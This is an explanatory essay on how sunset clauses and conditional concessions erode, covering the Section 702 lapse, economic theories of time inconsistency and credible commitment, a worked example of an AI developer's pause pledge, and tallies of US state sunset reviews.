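# How Sunset Clauses and Conditional Concessions Erode in Technology Governance

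## What sunset clauses and conditional concessions are, and what counts as erosion

A sunset clause ends a law, power or right on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures attach them to measures they hesitate to make permanent. Governments and companies also make conditional concessions, in which a benefit depends on a condition, or a company makes a promise and regulators hold back. Copyrights and drug patents run for fixed terms, surveillance powers come up for renewal every few years, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published pledges about how they will handle dangerous models.

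A surveillance law can lapse without immediately ending the surveillance it authorised. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lapsed on 12 June 2026, had let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a separate court order for each target. McKinney (2026) welcomed the lapse in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. But the collection continued, because a transition clause in the statute lets any order in force on the day of expiry run until its own end date (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The supervising court had approved another year of collection on 17 March (*Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, 2026, from the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group), so the agencies can continue for nine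 months after the law lapsed.

### Two kinds of bargain

Most legislation stays in force until a legislature repeals it. A sunset clause instead sets a date on which a law, or part of it, expires. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, notes that most such clauses also contain a procedure for renewal, so the date serves as a deadline for lawmakers to decide whether to extend the law. In a typical example, three sections of Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 were due to lapse early in 2007 unless both Houses of Parliament passed a resolution to extend them.

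English parliaments were using sunset clauses by 1500, and the acts that suspended habeas corpus from 1689 onwards all had expiry dates. Until 1777, those acts lasted five months on average, according to Prospect magazine. Thomas Jefferson held that every law naturally expires after 19 years, which people then considered the length of a generation.

Under a related mechanism, the general sunset law, a legislature reviews whole agencies or programmes on a schedule. In Texas, for example, each state agency evaluates itself, the staff of a sunset commission analyse it independently, and the commission then holds public hearings (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026). *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) distinguishes the standard sunset from the conditional sunset, where an evaluation of the law determines whether the sunset takes effect.

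A conditional concession is a benefit or permission given on a condition, or a promise that a company makes in exchange for approval, goodwill or lighter regulation. For example, a patent office grants an inventor exclusive rights for a limited term on the condition that the inventor publishes how the invention works. An AI developer might promise to test its models for severe risks in the hope that legislators will see less need for a statute. If no law required the promise when the company made it, the promise is a voluntary commitment.

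The two directions differ in how well the exchange is documented. A government that has granted a benefit can point to the grant and its terms, and it usually has some power to take the benefit back. When a company makes a voluntary commitment, the government's half of the exchange is a law it did not pass, and documents seldom show that legislators held back because of the promise. If the company later drops the promise, it is hard to prove what the company received in return.

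A sunset clause is often also a concession that a majority makes to its doubters. Molloy and colleagues borrow a description of it as the "spoonful of sugar" that gets an unpalatable bill through parliament. In an American case they cite, Congress passed President George W. Bush's first tax cut in 2001, set to expire at the end of 2010, and its Republican backers began to campaign against that date almost at once. Tax sunsets also help legislators get round budget rules, so not every such end date was a promise to opponents. Where it was, the opponents had already voted for the bill by the time the other side went back on the promise.

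### How a limit loosens

Erosion is the loosening of a bargain's limit by extension, weakening or evasion, without a new exchange that justifies it.

Extension moves the end date later. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had 16 sections that were due to end on 31 December 2005. Congress allowed three more months and then renewed most of them in March 2006 (Gersen, 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). When a concession is extended, it matters who receives the extra time. A longer term for future holders changes an offer that nobody has yet accepted, while a longer term for existing holders, such as the twenty years that Congress added to existing copyrights in 1998, raises the reward for work already done.

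Weakening keeps the promise in place but changes its condition. For example, an AI developer that promised an outside audit before every release weakens that promise if it later commits only to considering one.

Evasion means keeping the benefit past the limit by another legal or practical route while the limit formally remains in place. Drug makers do this through evergreening, in which they obtain later patents on variants of a medicine whose first patent is about to expire. Surveillance agencies have similar options. Before Section 702 lapsed, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the government could still gather foreign intelligence under several other authorities. The Congressional Research Service reports that six days before the expiry, two Senate committee chairs asked the Secretary of State to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to fill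 the gap.

An executive order of that sort would be evasion. The transition clause that has kept the collection going is harder to call evasion, because Congress enacted it as part of the limit. Once the court's approval runs out, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target. If they apply for those orders, they will be respecting the expiry, no matter how much intelligence they still obtain.

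### When a renewal is not erosion

Molloy and colleagues cite an international study by John Finn, who concluded that anti-terrorism laws with sunset clauses very rarely expire. Finn thought a sunset clause still works if it gives legislators better information and makes them deliberate, whatever they then decide. McGarrity and colleagues, who studied Australia's anti-terror laws, thought it unrealistic to expect every law with a sunset clause to lapse, since renewal will sometimes be the right decision.

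If renewal never counts against a sunset clause, almost any renewal can pass as a success so long as somebody held a debate. Molloy and colleagues accept Finn's point and blame the reviews, many of which were thin. In 2006, only 13 members attended the House of Commons' first debate on renewing the system of control orders on suspects, which Parliament had created a year earlier. Four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate on whether to continue the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, one of whom was the minister who had proposed it. Molloy (2021) argues in *Approach with Caution* that a sunset clause without effective review can do harm, because it helps emergency powers pass and then does nothing to stop them from becoming normal.

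A condition may also deserve to change because it was poorly drafted. The Canadian sections mentioned above were to lapse at the end of "the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006", a date that few people outside Parliament could work out. Replacing such a formula with a calendar date would alter the limit and improve it. Australia offers a larger example. Since 2003 its regulations and other delegated legislation have expired after ten years unless an exemption or a deferral applies. A review of the scheme after its first decade found it effective overall and proposed corrections, which a 2018 bill carried out.

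### Telling adaptation from erosion

Four questions help to separate a justified change from erosion.

Molloy and colleagues suggest what to look for in a real review: a defined subject, a date late enough for evidence to exist, a competent and preferably independent reviewer, and a report that the legislature has to consider. Tasmania's Climate Change (State Action) Act 2008, for example, requires the review to cover how far the Act is achieving its objects and whether further legislation is necessary. The length of a debate is weaker evidence than it looks. A House of Commons committee spent only 32 minutes on whether to renew the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 for another five years, but the Act, as passed, required an independent reviewer to report on its operation every year and the minister to lay each report before Parliament. The committee members may have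 known those reports well or never read them. Poor information can also weaken a review. Emily Berman examined debates in the US Congress on counter-terrorism laws and found that legislators went on relying on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because they had failed to ask for better.

*Did the public get something in return?* The return might be a new duty on the holder of the benefit or a narrower power. It might also be good evidence that the measure works, which the public previously had to take on trust. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 illustrate the difference. One would extend Section 702 without amendment, while the other would add a new limit on the power by requiring officials to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications.

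A request for change from the party that benefits is a reason for suspicion, but not a strong one by itself, because that party often knows most about how the measure works in practice. Molloy and colleagues see the same trade-off when agencies review their own powers, because the agencies are close to the data but may be inclined to paint a favourable picture. Pressure from beneficiaries can also end the reviews. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that 12 US states had stopped their legislative sunset reviews, for reasons that included intensive lobbying by vested interests, cost and low public participation.

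*Did whoever made the change disclose it?* Legislatures amend statutes in public, so most extensions pass this test. Changes to orders and other instruments made under a statute may not be disclosed. As of 22 June 2026, the court order that allows Section 702 collection to continue into 2027 was still unpublished, although the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked for its release. A company can rewrite a pledge on its website without a vote or an announcement, and outsiders will notice only if someone has kept the earlier text.

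The question of whether anything was given in return matters most, because erosion is by definition a loosening without a new exchange. The other three questions help establish whether a supposed exchange was genuine. A company that quietly deletes a promise, without a review and for nothing in return, is an easy case. Most extensions of statutes are harder to judge, because the review is usually partial and the legislature usually changes something.

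### Default at expiry, and who can enforce

Much depends on the default at expiry, which is whether the benefit ends or continues if nobody acts by the deadline. Gersen writes that temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules", and argues that the difference is large because it is so hard to get anything through a legislature. Opponents of a permanent US law normally need both houses of Congress and the president to repeal it, while opponents of a temporary one need only prevent its renewal. Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the First Congress, in a debate on whether a law on import duties should have an end date. He said that without one, the president or a single house could block the law's repeal.

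Alexander Hamilton expected a further benefit from temporary measures. He argued in the *Federalist Papers* that the US Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations would oblige Congress to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in front of the voters. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Temporary laws may be easier to pass, and legislators may look less carefully at a renewal than at a new bill. If so, a series of short laws could keep a bad policy going longer than a single permanent law would.

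An end date does not always work against the powerful. When a temporary measure is a restriction, inaction by lawmakers favours the people it restricts. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. A bill to make the ban permanent failed to pass, so the ban lapsed without the gun makers and buyers it had restricted having to win a vote.

Details of procedure can reverse the default from expiry to renewal. In the United Kingdom, a minister's order to renew a power may need the approval of both Houses of Parliament before it takes effect. Under the alternative "negative" procedure, the order becomes law after a set period unless either House objects.

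Conditional concessions tend to have a weaker default than sunset clauses, because the benefit continues unless somebody notices a breach and has the standing to act on it. States are well placed to enforce what companies owe them. For example, a company that refuses a valid Section 702 order faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center. A member of the public who has relied on an AI developer's voluntary commitment has no comparable remedy, unless the promise also appears in a contract, a licence or a statute, or a regulator treats the breach as deception.

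Evidence on how such bargains fare comes from theory, counts of expiring laws, experiments, legislative histories and data on drug markets. For company promises, the best sources are enforcement records, audits and comparisons of successive versions of the same pledge. Case histories add motives and the sequence of events, but people tend to write them about bargains that collapsed, so they are a poor guide to how many held.

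## Theory: why a bargain that suited both sides later comes undone

In many bargains with a built-in limit, one side benefits before the other. A patent holder has years of exclusive sales before anyone else may use the invention freely. A government can use an emergency power as soon as the bill passes, while the opponents it won over wait for the expiry date. Gersen describes the same problem in deals between legislators and lobby groups, since no legislator can promise that a later legislature will honour them. Theorists disagree about who breaks the bargain during the wait, and why.

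### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the outset but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They imagined a government that knows how its policies work and pursues goals everyone agrees on. If it picks the best available action at every moment, it still does worse than if it followed a fixed rule, because citizens act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

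Two periods are enough for the mathematics. The government chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, citizens make decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. Citizens settle x₁ with π₂ already in mind, so x₁ is a function X₁(π₁, π₂), while x₂ is a function X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). By the second period x₁ is history, and a government that decides afresh will choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

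The plan that would have been best from the start satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term measures how the prospect of π₂ changed what people did in the first period. Unless that term is zero, the government will want to depart from its own best plan once the second period arrives.

Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, but if houses go up it will pay for dams and levees to protect them. Builders know this, so a policy of not building dams does not deter them, and a law against building is needed to keep houses out. Patents are another example. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government known to do this would get fewer inventions.

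The government in Kydland and Prescott's model weighs the whole future, so they insist that short-sightedness is not the cause. The problem arises because the government cannot make later policymakers count the effect that their choices have on people deciding now. Nor does it depend on greed or a clash of interests. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that it arises even in a society of identical households.

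The theory explains some kinds of erosion better than others. It works well for sunset clauses added to win over doubters, because the expiry date is no longer needed to secure their votes once the bill has passed. It is a poor fit for patents and copyrights, since Kydland and Prescott's reasoning implies that a government will be tempted to shorten protection once a work exists, but the 1998 copyright extension lengthened it. A longer term cannot encourage an author to write a book that already exists, a point economists have since quantified for copyright. Explaining extensions requires asking who pressed for them.

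### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes a different problem, using cases that included mining and oil companies in poorer countries. Before a mine exists, the host government has ore but little capital or expertise, nobody knows whether the deposit will be profitable, and the company can invest elsewhere. The government therefore offers generous terms. Ten years later, the mine is built and profitable, and officials have learned the business. The company cannot move the mine, so the government raises taxes or demands a share of the ownership. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date as the company's investment becomes a sunk cost.

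In Kydland and Prescott's model, a government abandons its plan because the reasons for it no longer apply. In Vernon's account, the reasons for the bargain may still hold, but bargaining power has shifted to the side that has not yet done its part.

The idea also applies to voluntary commitments, but here the legislature performs first, by leaving an industry alone in return for a promise. While it holds back, the industry gains customers, employees and investors who would all object to a strict law. The parallel is only partial, because a legislature can still pass a statute after a company drops its promise, while a mining company has no comparable remedy for its mine. But the legislature has lost time and the chance to act while the industry was small.

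### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a minority can get its way against a much larger public. Everyone in a group benefits from successful lobbying, including members who did nothing to help. In a large group, each member is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, and often nobody does it. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily. If a rule brings one company $100 million a year and costs each of 100 million people a dollar, the company can afford a permanent staff to defend it, while hardly anyone else will spend an afternoon opposing it.

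Expiry dates increase this imbalance. Underhill and Ayres note that people who gain from a new law, or come to rely on it, are likely to join the campaign to renew it. Some of them may have had no interest in the subject when the law passed. Meanwhile, opponents have to organise again each time the law comes up for renewal.

Olson's reasoning gives a clear prediction only where the losses are scattered. A company that sells generic medicines loses a great deal when a patent on a best-selling drug runs longer, and it has its own lawyers. Where both sides are small and well funded, the theory does not predict which will win.

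### Renewal dates as occasions to collect money

Olson's lobbyists want the benefit to last for ever. Fred McChesney, a legal scholar and economist, examined the legislators' side. In *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, Sidak summarises the argument of McChesney's book *Money for Nothing* (1997) as being that self-interested politicians take a portion of private wealth in return for not taking all of it.

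An earlier article, *On the Accelerating Rate and Decreasing Durability of Tax Reform* (Doernberg and McChesney, 1987), treats a tax law as a contract under which private interests pay legislators to help them or leave them alone. Doernberg and McChesney argue that Congress had moved from long contracts to short ones, partly because its own organisation had changed and partly because more groups were willing to bargain. Their evidence includes John Witte's study of 88 tax breaks, which Congress had modified 318 times, 164 of them between 1970 and 1981. But the study covered only tax breaks in force between 1974 and 1982, so it omits changes to those Congress had already abolished and may undercount the changes made in earlier decades.

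A law that expires every year or two suits this business well. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, which opposes sunset clauses, argues that because a legislator can let a tax credit lapse by doing nothing, a threat of expiry is easier to believe than a threat of repeal and worth more money to prevent. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when a staff member asked why these credits were never made permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed in his 2011 budget to make the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans wrote asking him to extend and improve it instead.

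The anecdotes are second-hand, and the senators may have had other reasons. A tax cut with an end date looks cheaper under budget rules, and Viswanathan (2007) argues in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* that legislators use such dates to enact what is really permanent law. The resulting uncertainty gives legislators a chance to extract money from lobbyists.

Gersen doubts that temporary laws bring legislators more money overall. An interest group will pay less for a benefit that lasts three years than for one that lasts thirty, so the price should fall with the term. Kysar replies that campaign finance law caps what a donor can give at any one time, so a legislator can collect more from ten small deals than from one large one. If she is right, legislators will usually pass one short extension after another rather than let a law expire or make it permanent.

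### Effects that outlast the law

Even when a law does expire, its effects may last. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose that governments use this deliberately, as a gentle way to change behaviour. Their case study is a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois. Under a ban, bar owners and their customers have to change their habits. If the ban then ends, going back means adjusting again, and some will keep their new habits. Frank Fagan discusses the same phenomenon in *After the Sunset* (2013), calling it the residual effect of temporary legislation.

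Ginsburg and colleagues see the lasting effect of a temporary law as an advantage, because it lets a government correct a bad habit without a permanent prohibition. The effect looks less attractive when the law was made temporary to win over doubters. An agency that builds databases and trains analysts under a temporary power will still have them after the power lapses, unless the law requires it to delete the data. Opponents who accepted the power because it would last only five years would then get only part of what they expected from its expiry.

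### The case for temporary laws

Gersen defends temporary legislation by starting from the possibility that the first decision was wrong. A legislature that must decide again after a few years will know at least as much as it did the first time, and usually more. A second vote is most useful when the legislature was very uncertain at the start. If its first decision was probably right, voting again adds little information and gives opponents a chance to end a good policy.

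The case for temporary laws is strongest for new dangers. People tend to judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, so after a disaster they often overestimate the chance of another, and politicians come under pressure to do something. A temporary law lets them act at once and postpone the long-term commitment until the alarm has died down. Kysar objects that people may also demand too little protection against a new risk, because they resist accepting a certain loss now to avoid a larger one later. In that case, an expiry date removes a safeguard that was already too weak.

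Repeated votes may also keep interest groups honest. An interest group often knows more than legislators do about its own industry and has reason to hide what hurts its case. If it must come back in three years, legislators can punish it for misleading them. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors provide money in stages so that they can stop funding a company that has not done what its founders promised.

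Gersen acknowledges weaknesses in using temporary laws as experiments. Legislators can ignore the new information. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on whom employers hired. People may also behave differently when they know a law is temporary. If Congress suspended the tax on capital gains for a year, investors would rush to sell within that year, and the measure would look more powerful than a permanent version could be. Companies facing a costly rule that may soon lapse would put off complying, and the rule would look useless. Legislators would then choose the wrong law to extend. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws work better as experiments when the information comes from outside, such as from scientific research that continues while the law is in force.

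Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, bases a method for regulating new technology on the informational argument. Her examples are platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, which did not fit the existing rules for taxis and hotels. She proposes experimental regulations that apply for a limited time and on a small scale, perhaps in a single city, after which the regulator evaluates the results. When a technology is too immature to regulate sensibly, she prefers a sunrise clause, which brings a rule into force later and only if certain conditions hold. Kysar's presumption against expiring laws is weaker for experiments and emergencies, so the two are closer on new technology than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly over ordinary legislation, above all tax.

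Hamilton, who wanted regular votes on the army, thought each vote would give the opposition a chance to alert the public. He also thought a majority bent on abusing its power would struggle to hold together through a series of them.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates Hamilton's point. Suppose a surveillance power has a 90% chance of winning each renewal vote, and the votes are independent. Its chance of surviving five votes is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that it lapses. After seven votes, it is more likely to have lapsed than not. Seven votes take seven years if they are annual and thirty-five if they are held every five years, so frequent review can matter even when each vote looks like a formality.

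The chance of surviving repeated renewal votes depends heavily on whether the votes are independent. If they are, and each has a 90% chance of passing, the chance of surviving five is about 59%. If the same coalition stays in control and the first vote settles the rest, the chance stays at 90%. If each renewal makes the next one easier, because agencies and contractors come to depend on the power, the chance lies between these two figures. With chances of 90, 93, 95, 97 and 99% at successive votes, it is about 76%. A lapse is also not always final, since the legislature can pass the law again the following month.

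Frequent votes also take up later legislatures' time. Gersen and Kysar both cite a study that found expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of 56% of committee chairs in Congress. Gersen describes this as a transfer of control over the agenda from future leaders to the present majority. Kysar considers it harmful because one legislature decides how the next will spend its time.

### A pledge to pause, worked through

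In the next illustration, also with invented figures, an AI developer gains $0.5 billion in goodwill by pledging to pause training if its models reach a dangerous capability. The pause would cost $3 billion, and the company estimates a 10% chance that it will ever be triggered. The expected cost is 0.1 × $3 billion = $0.3 billion, so the pledge is worth a net $0.2 billion on the day of signing.

Then a model reaches the threshold, and the 10% chance becomes a certainty. The company has already received the goodwill. Keeping the promise would now cost it $3 billion, while breaking it would cost $2 billion in lost reputation, so the company breaks it.

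Nobody in this example has to lie. A company that intends to pause will sign, and so will one that foresees its own breach. The second company expects to do slightly better, because its expected cost is only 0.1 × $2 billion = $0.2 billion. The public therefore learns little from a signature about what the company will do.

An open breach may never happen, because the company can rewrite the pledge first. As its models improve, the chance of a trigger rises. When that chance reaches 50%, a company that expects to break its promise faces an expected loss of 0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion. If it can soften the wording now and lose only $0.3 billion from bad publicity, it will. On these assumptions, the company weakens the pledge shortly before the pledge would have constrained it.

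If breaking the promise cost $3.5 billion instead, the company would pause. It would still be willing to sign, because a company that keeps its word never pays the penalty, so its expected cost would remain $0.3 billion. Reluctance to accept a heavier penalty is therefore better evidence of a company's intentions than the pledge itself, although a company might also be reluctant because it fears an unfair accusation.

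A pause by rivals can have the same effect, because much of the $3 billion cost comes from losing ground to competitors. If a general pause cut that cost to $1 billion, the $2 billion loss of reputation would be enough to keep the company to its word. But each rival faces a similar calculation and will pause only if it believes the others will. A company can avoid this problem by promising to pause only if its competitors do, but that promise will never bind if one of them refuses.

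### Devices for making promises credible

Economists have looked for ways to raise the cost of breaking a promise before the temptation arrives. Oliver Williamson's article *Credible Commitments* (1983) examines trade between companies in which a supplier has to build specialised equipment that will be nearly worthless if the customer walks away. The customer can reassure the supplier by giving a "hostage", something of its own that it would lose by walking away. In the example of the pledge, the developer could deposit $1.5 billion with a third party, which it would forfeit if it failed to pause. Breaking the promise would then cost $3.5 billion in all, which is more than the pause would cost.

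A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it and of little use to the party that holds it. Williamson remarked that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one, since the captor will be less tempted to keep her. A cash bond fails this test if the holder may keep the money, because the holder then profits from declaring a breach. Paying forfeited money to a third party would remove that motive, but someone would still have to decide whether the dangerous capability has appeared, and the company would usually have the best evidence and the most to lose from the answer.

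Outside enforcers are another remedy. Gersen cites an argument by William Landes and Richard Posner that independent courts make bargains with legislators more durable, because judges keep applying a statute after the majority that passed it has gone. But courts can do this only while the statute stands, and the current majority can amend it. A company that signs a contract has less freedom because it needs the other party's consent to change the terms.

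A legislature can also write the consequence into the law, so that nobody has to decide on it later. Underhill and Ayres distinguish two kinds of conditional sunset. Under the permissive version, a law lapses if an evaluation finds it ineffective, but a favourable finding only allows the legislature to renew it. Under the mandatory version, a favourable finding keeps the law in force without a further vote. Such a clause may appeal to both sides of a dispute, since each can expect the evaluation to prove it right. In 2010, Congress used a related device when it made the repeal of the ban on openly gay members of the armed forces conditional on a review by the Department of Defense.

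Kysar's objection to sunset clauses also applies to automatic triggers. Congress enforces its own procedural rules, and it has repeatedly set aside its budget rules when they became inconvenient. A trigger binds only to the extent that someone other than the promisor controls it. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is consistent with this, finding that reviews of state agencies and rules are most effective when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice.

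These models identify the quantities that decide whether a bargain lasts, but not their values, so they cannot show how often bargains fail. If the chance of winning each renewal vote is 99% instead of 90%, the surveillance power has a 95% chance of surviving five votes, and review hardly matters. If breaking a pledge costs a company $4 billion instead of $2 billion, the company keeps the pledge. Gersen had no comprehensive study of temporary and permanent laws to draw on, only cases with different outcomes. In tax law, for example, Congress let an exclusion for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992 and made a credit for low-income housing permanent.

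## Counts and experiments: what usually happens when a sunset date arrives

Since Gersen wrote, researchers have counted what happened to whole groups of laws and agencies, and run experiments on how people respond to an end date. According to the counts, most of the Israeli parliament's temporary laws expired, while American state legislatures renewed most of the boards and statutes they reviewed.

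### Why famous cases give no base rate

The base rate is the share of all sunset dates on which the law or power actually ends. To estimate it, a researcher needs a list of laws chosen without regard to how they turned out, and case studies seldom start from one. Writers on sunset clauses often cite the PATRIOT Act and the Bush tax cuts because Congress extended them. Few people have reason to write about a temporary law that ends on schedule. A few lapses, such as that of the assault weapons ban, do become famous, but only after a bitter fight.

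Counting every law removes this bias but creates another problem, because most laws are routine. Suppose a legislature passes 100 temporary laws. Eighty are housekeeping measures, of which 70 expire, and 20 are contested, of which 4 expire. Overall, 74% of the laws expire, but the legislature renews 80% of the contested ones. This may explain why Finn concluded that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire, even though most laws did expire in a count of all temporary ones.

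### Temporary laws in Israel

That count comes from the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who used several methods to study temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. The resulting article, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), appeared when there was very little empirical work on the subject. In a summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. The share was similar in the twentieth, with 100 temporary provisions among 625 laws, or 16%, according to Shomrim's news report *The political turmoil*.

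Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, and Bar-Siman-Tov contrasts this with the common assumption that such laws last forever. Many could still have been extended first, because a law that legislators extend three times and then drop counts as expired. Some temporary laws also deal with a situation that ends by itself, so their expiry is little evidence of whether a legislature can give up a power it would like to keep.

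Defenders of experimental legislation recommend evaluating a temporary law before each decision to extend it. Bar-Siman-Tov found a significant gap between that theory and how the Knesset used temporary laws. So even when a law expired on schedule, a review of the evidence was often not the reason.

### Reviews in eleven American states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and by 1982 another 35 states had followed. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, collects the results of 505 reviews of agencies, licensing boards and statutes in 11 states.

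| State | Years | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Alaska | 2012–2014 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Connecticut | 2013–2014 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Delaware | 2014 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Arizona | 2007–2013 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
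| Washington | 2007–2014 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Hawaii | 2010–2014 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All | | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio accounts for three-quarters of the endings. It reviews far more small boards and ad hoc committees than any other state, and without Ohio the share falls to about 11%. This is the housekeeping problem, and it means the chance of ending a board that matters to somebody is probably nearer one in ten than one in five.

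Regulation can continue after a board is abolished. After a 2002 review, Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with an electric current, then set up a committee under the State Board of Nursing to do the same job. In a separate sample of 15 reviews, which Baugus and Bose describe as unscientific, legislatures renewed seven boards or statutes with significant changes and five without, abolished two and postponed a decision on one.

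Renewal rates cover only states that still hold sunset reviews, so they leave out states where the limit on agencies stopped applying altogether. South Dakota suspended its sunset legislation in 1979 and Mississippi let its Sunset Act end in 1984, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. Florida gave up its sunset statute in 2011.

### How Texas does it

Texas has reviewed its agencies since 1977. State law abolishes each one on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for 12 more years. The schedule covers 134 agencies and other bodies, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The commission consists of five senators, five state representatives and two members of the public.

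Each two-year cycle starts in the autumn of an odd-numbered year. After an agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff ask whether the state still needs it, take confidential comments from people who deal with it and publish their recommendations. The commission then holds a public hearing and votes at a second meeting on what to propose. The proposals go into a bill, which legislators can amend like any other. If an agency's time runs out without a bill, it has up to a year to wind up its business.

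The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7% of the number of reviews) and another 54 by transferring or consolidating them (about 9%). The remaining reviews are not a clean count of renewals because they include repeat reviews of the same agency and reviews of bodies that are subject to review but not abolition, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution.

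Those exemptions protected nine of the 12 bodies in the 2024–25 round from abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Of the other three, the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission and continued the prison department for 12 years. It also continued the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, but moved its cybersecurity work to a new Texas Cyber Command.

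Of the agencies in this round, the lottery commission came closest to showing a sunset clause working as intended. The staff found that the lottery commission had often been passive in critical functions, and the Sunset Commission ordered a second review of its leadership. After what the final report calls "a series of missteps by the agency", legislators let its renewal bill fail and passed a different one. That law banned the courier services that buy lottery tickets for customers and limited how many tickets anyone can buy in one transaction. But the state still runs a lottery, now under the Department of Licensing and Regulation, and the Sunset Commission will review it again in 2028–29.

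The bill for the Texas Ethics Commission also failed, but the law exempts the commission from abolition, so it continued without the changes the reviewers had proposed. Its next review is 12 years away.

Legislators can also move the date. In 2023 the Texas Legislature postponed the abolition date of the Higher Education Coordinating Board from 2025 to 2029, which took the board out of the 2024–25 round. In 2025 it passed an act giving the State Board of Veterinary Medical Examiners until 2033 instead of 2027, subject to the outcome of another bill, and the veterinary board is absent from the commission's list for 2026–27. Tallies of reviews leave out postponed ones, so figures like those above understate how often an end date moves.

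### Why legislatures keep reviews that end so little

Baugus and Bose initially suspected that sunset reviews exist to bring in political favours, as McChesney's theory would predict. If so, party leaders should want control of the committees that run them. In the 25 states with available information, five committees were more partisan than the legislature as a whole and four involved its leaders, but only one state had both. This evidence is indirect, since Baugus and Bose did not track donations around review dates, but they concluded from it that favours were a side benefit of the reviews rather than their purpose.

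Their preferred explanation is that reviews give legislators a bargaining tool against the governor. After a legislature creates an agency, the governor runs it, and the agency drifts towards the governor's preferences. Most state legislators are part-time. They could threaten to cut funding, but a small board usually sits inside a large department, and few people would believe a threat to defund the whole department over one board. An expiry date lets legislators threaten the board alone. Texas once let its dental licensing board lapse after it failed to reach the compromise legislators wanted with another board.

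If Baugus and Bose are right, a high renewal rate does not show that sunset clauses fail. Agencies would be making concessions before the vote, under threat of termination, and renewal would not be erosion because the legislature got something in return. Their evidence is thin, consisting largely of a small sample of 15 outcomes and remarks by legislators, who have reason to think well of their own reviews. Nobody has measured how many of the changes agencies would have made anyway.

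### Estimates of the economic effect

Supporters of sunset reviews often point to money saved. The Texas commission estimates that it has returned $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985. Estimates like this depend on forecasts of what a change will save. Jonathan Waller compared state budgets in a 2009 doctoral thesis, which Baugus and Bose cite, and found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

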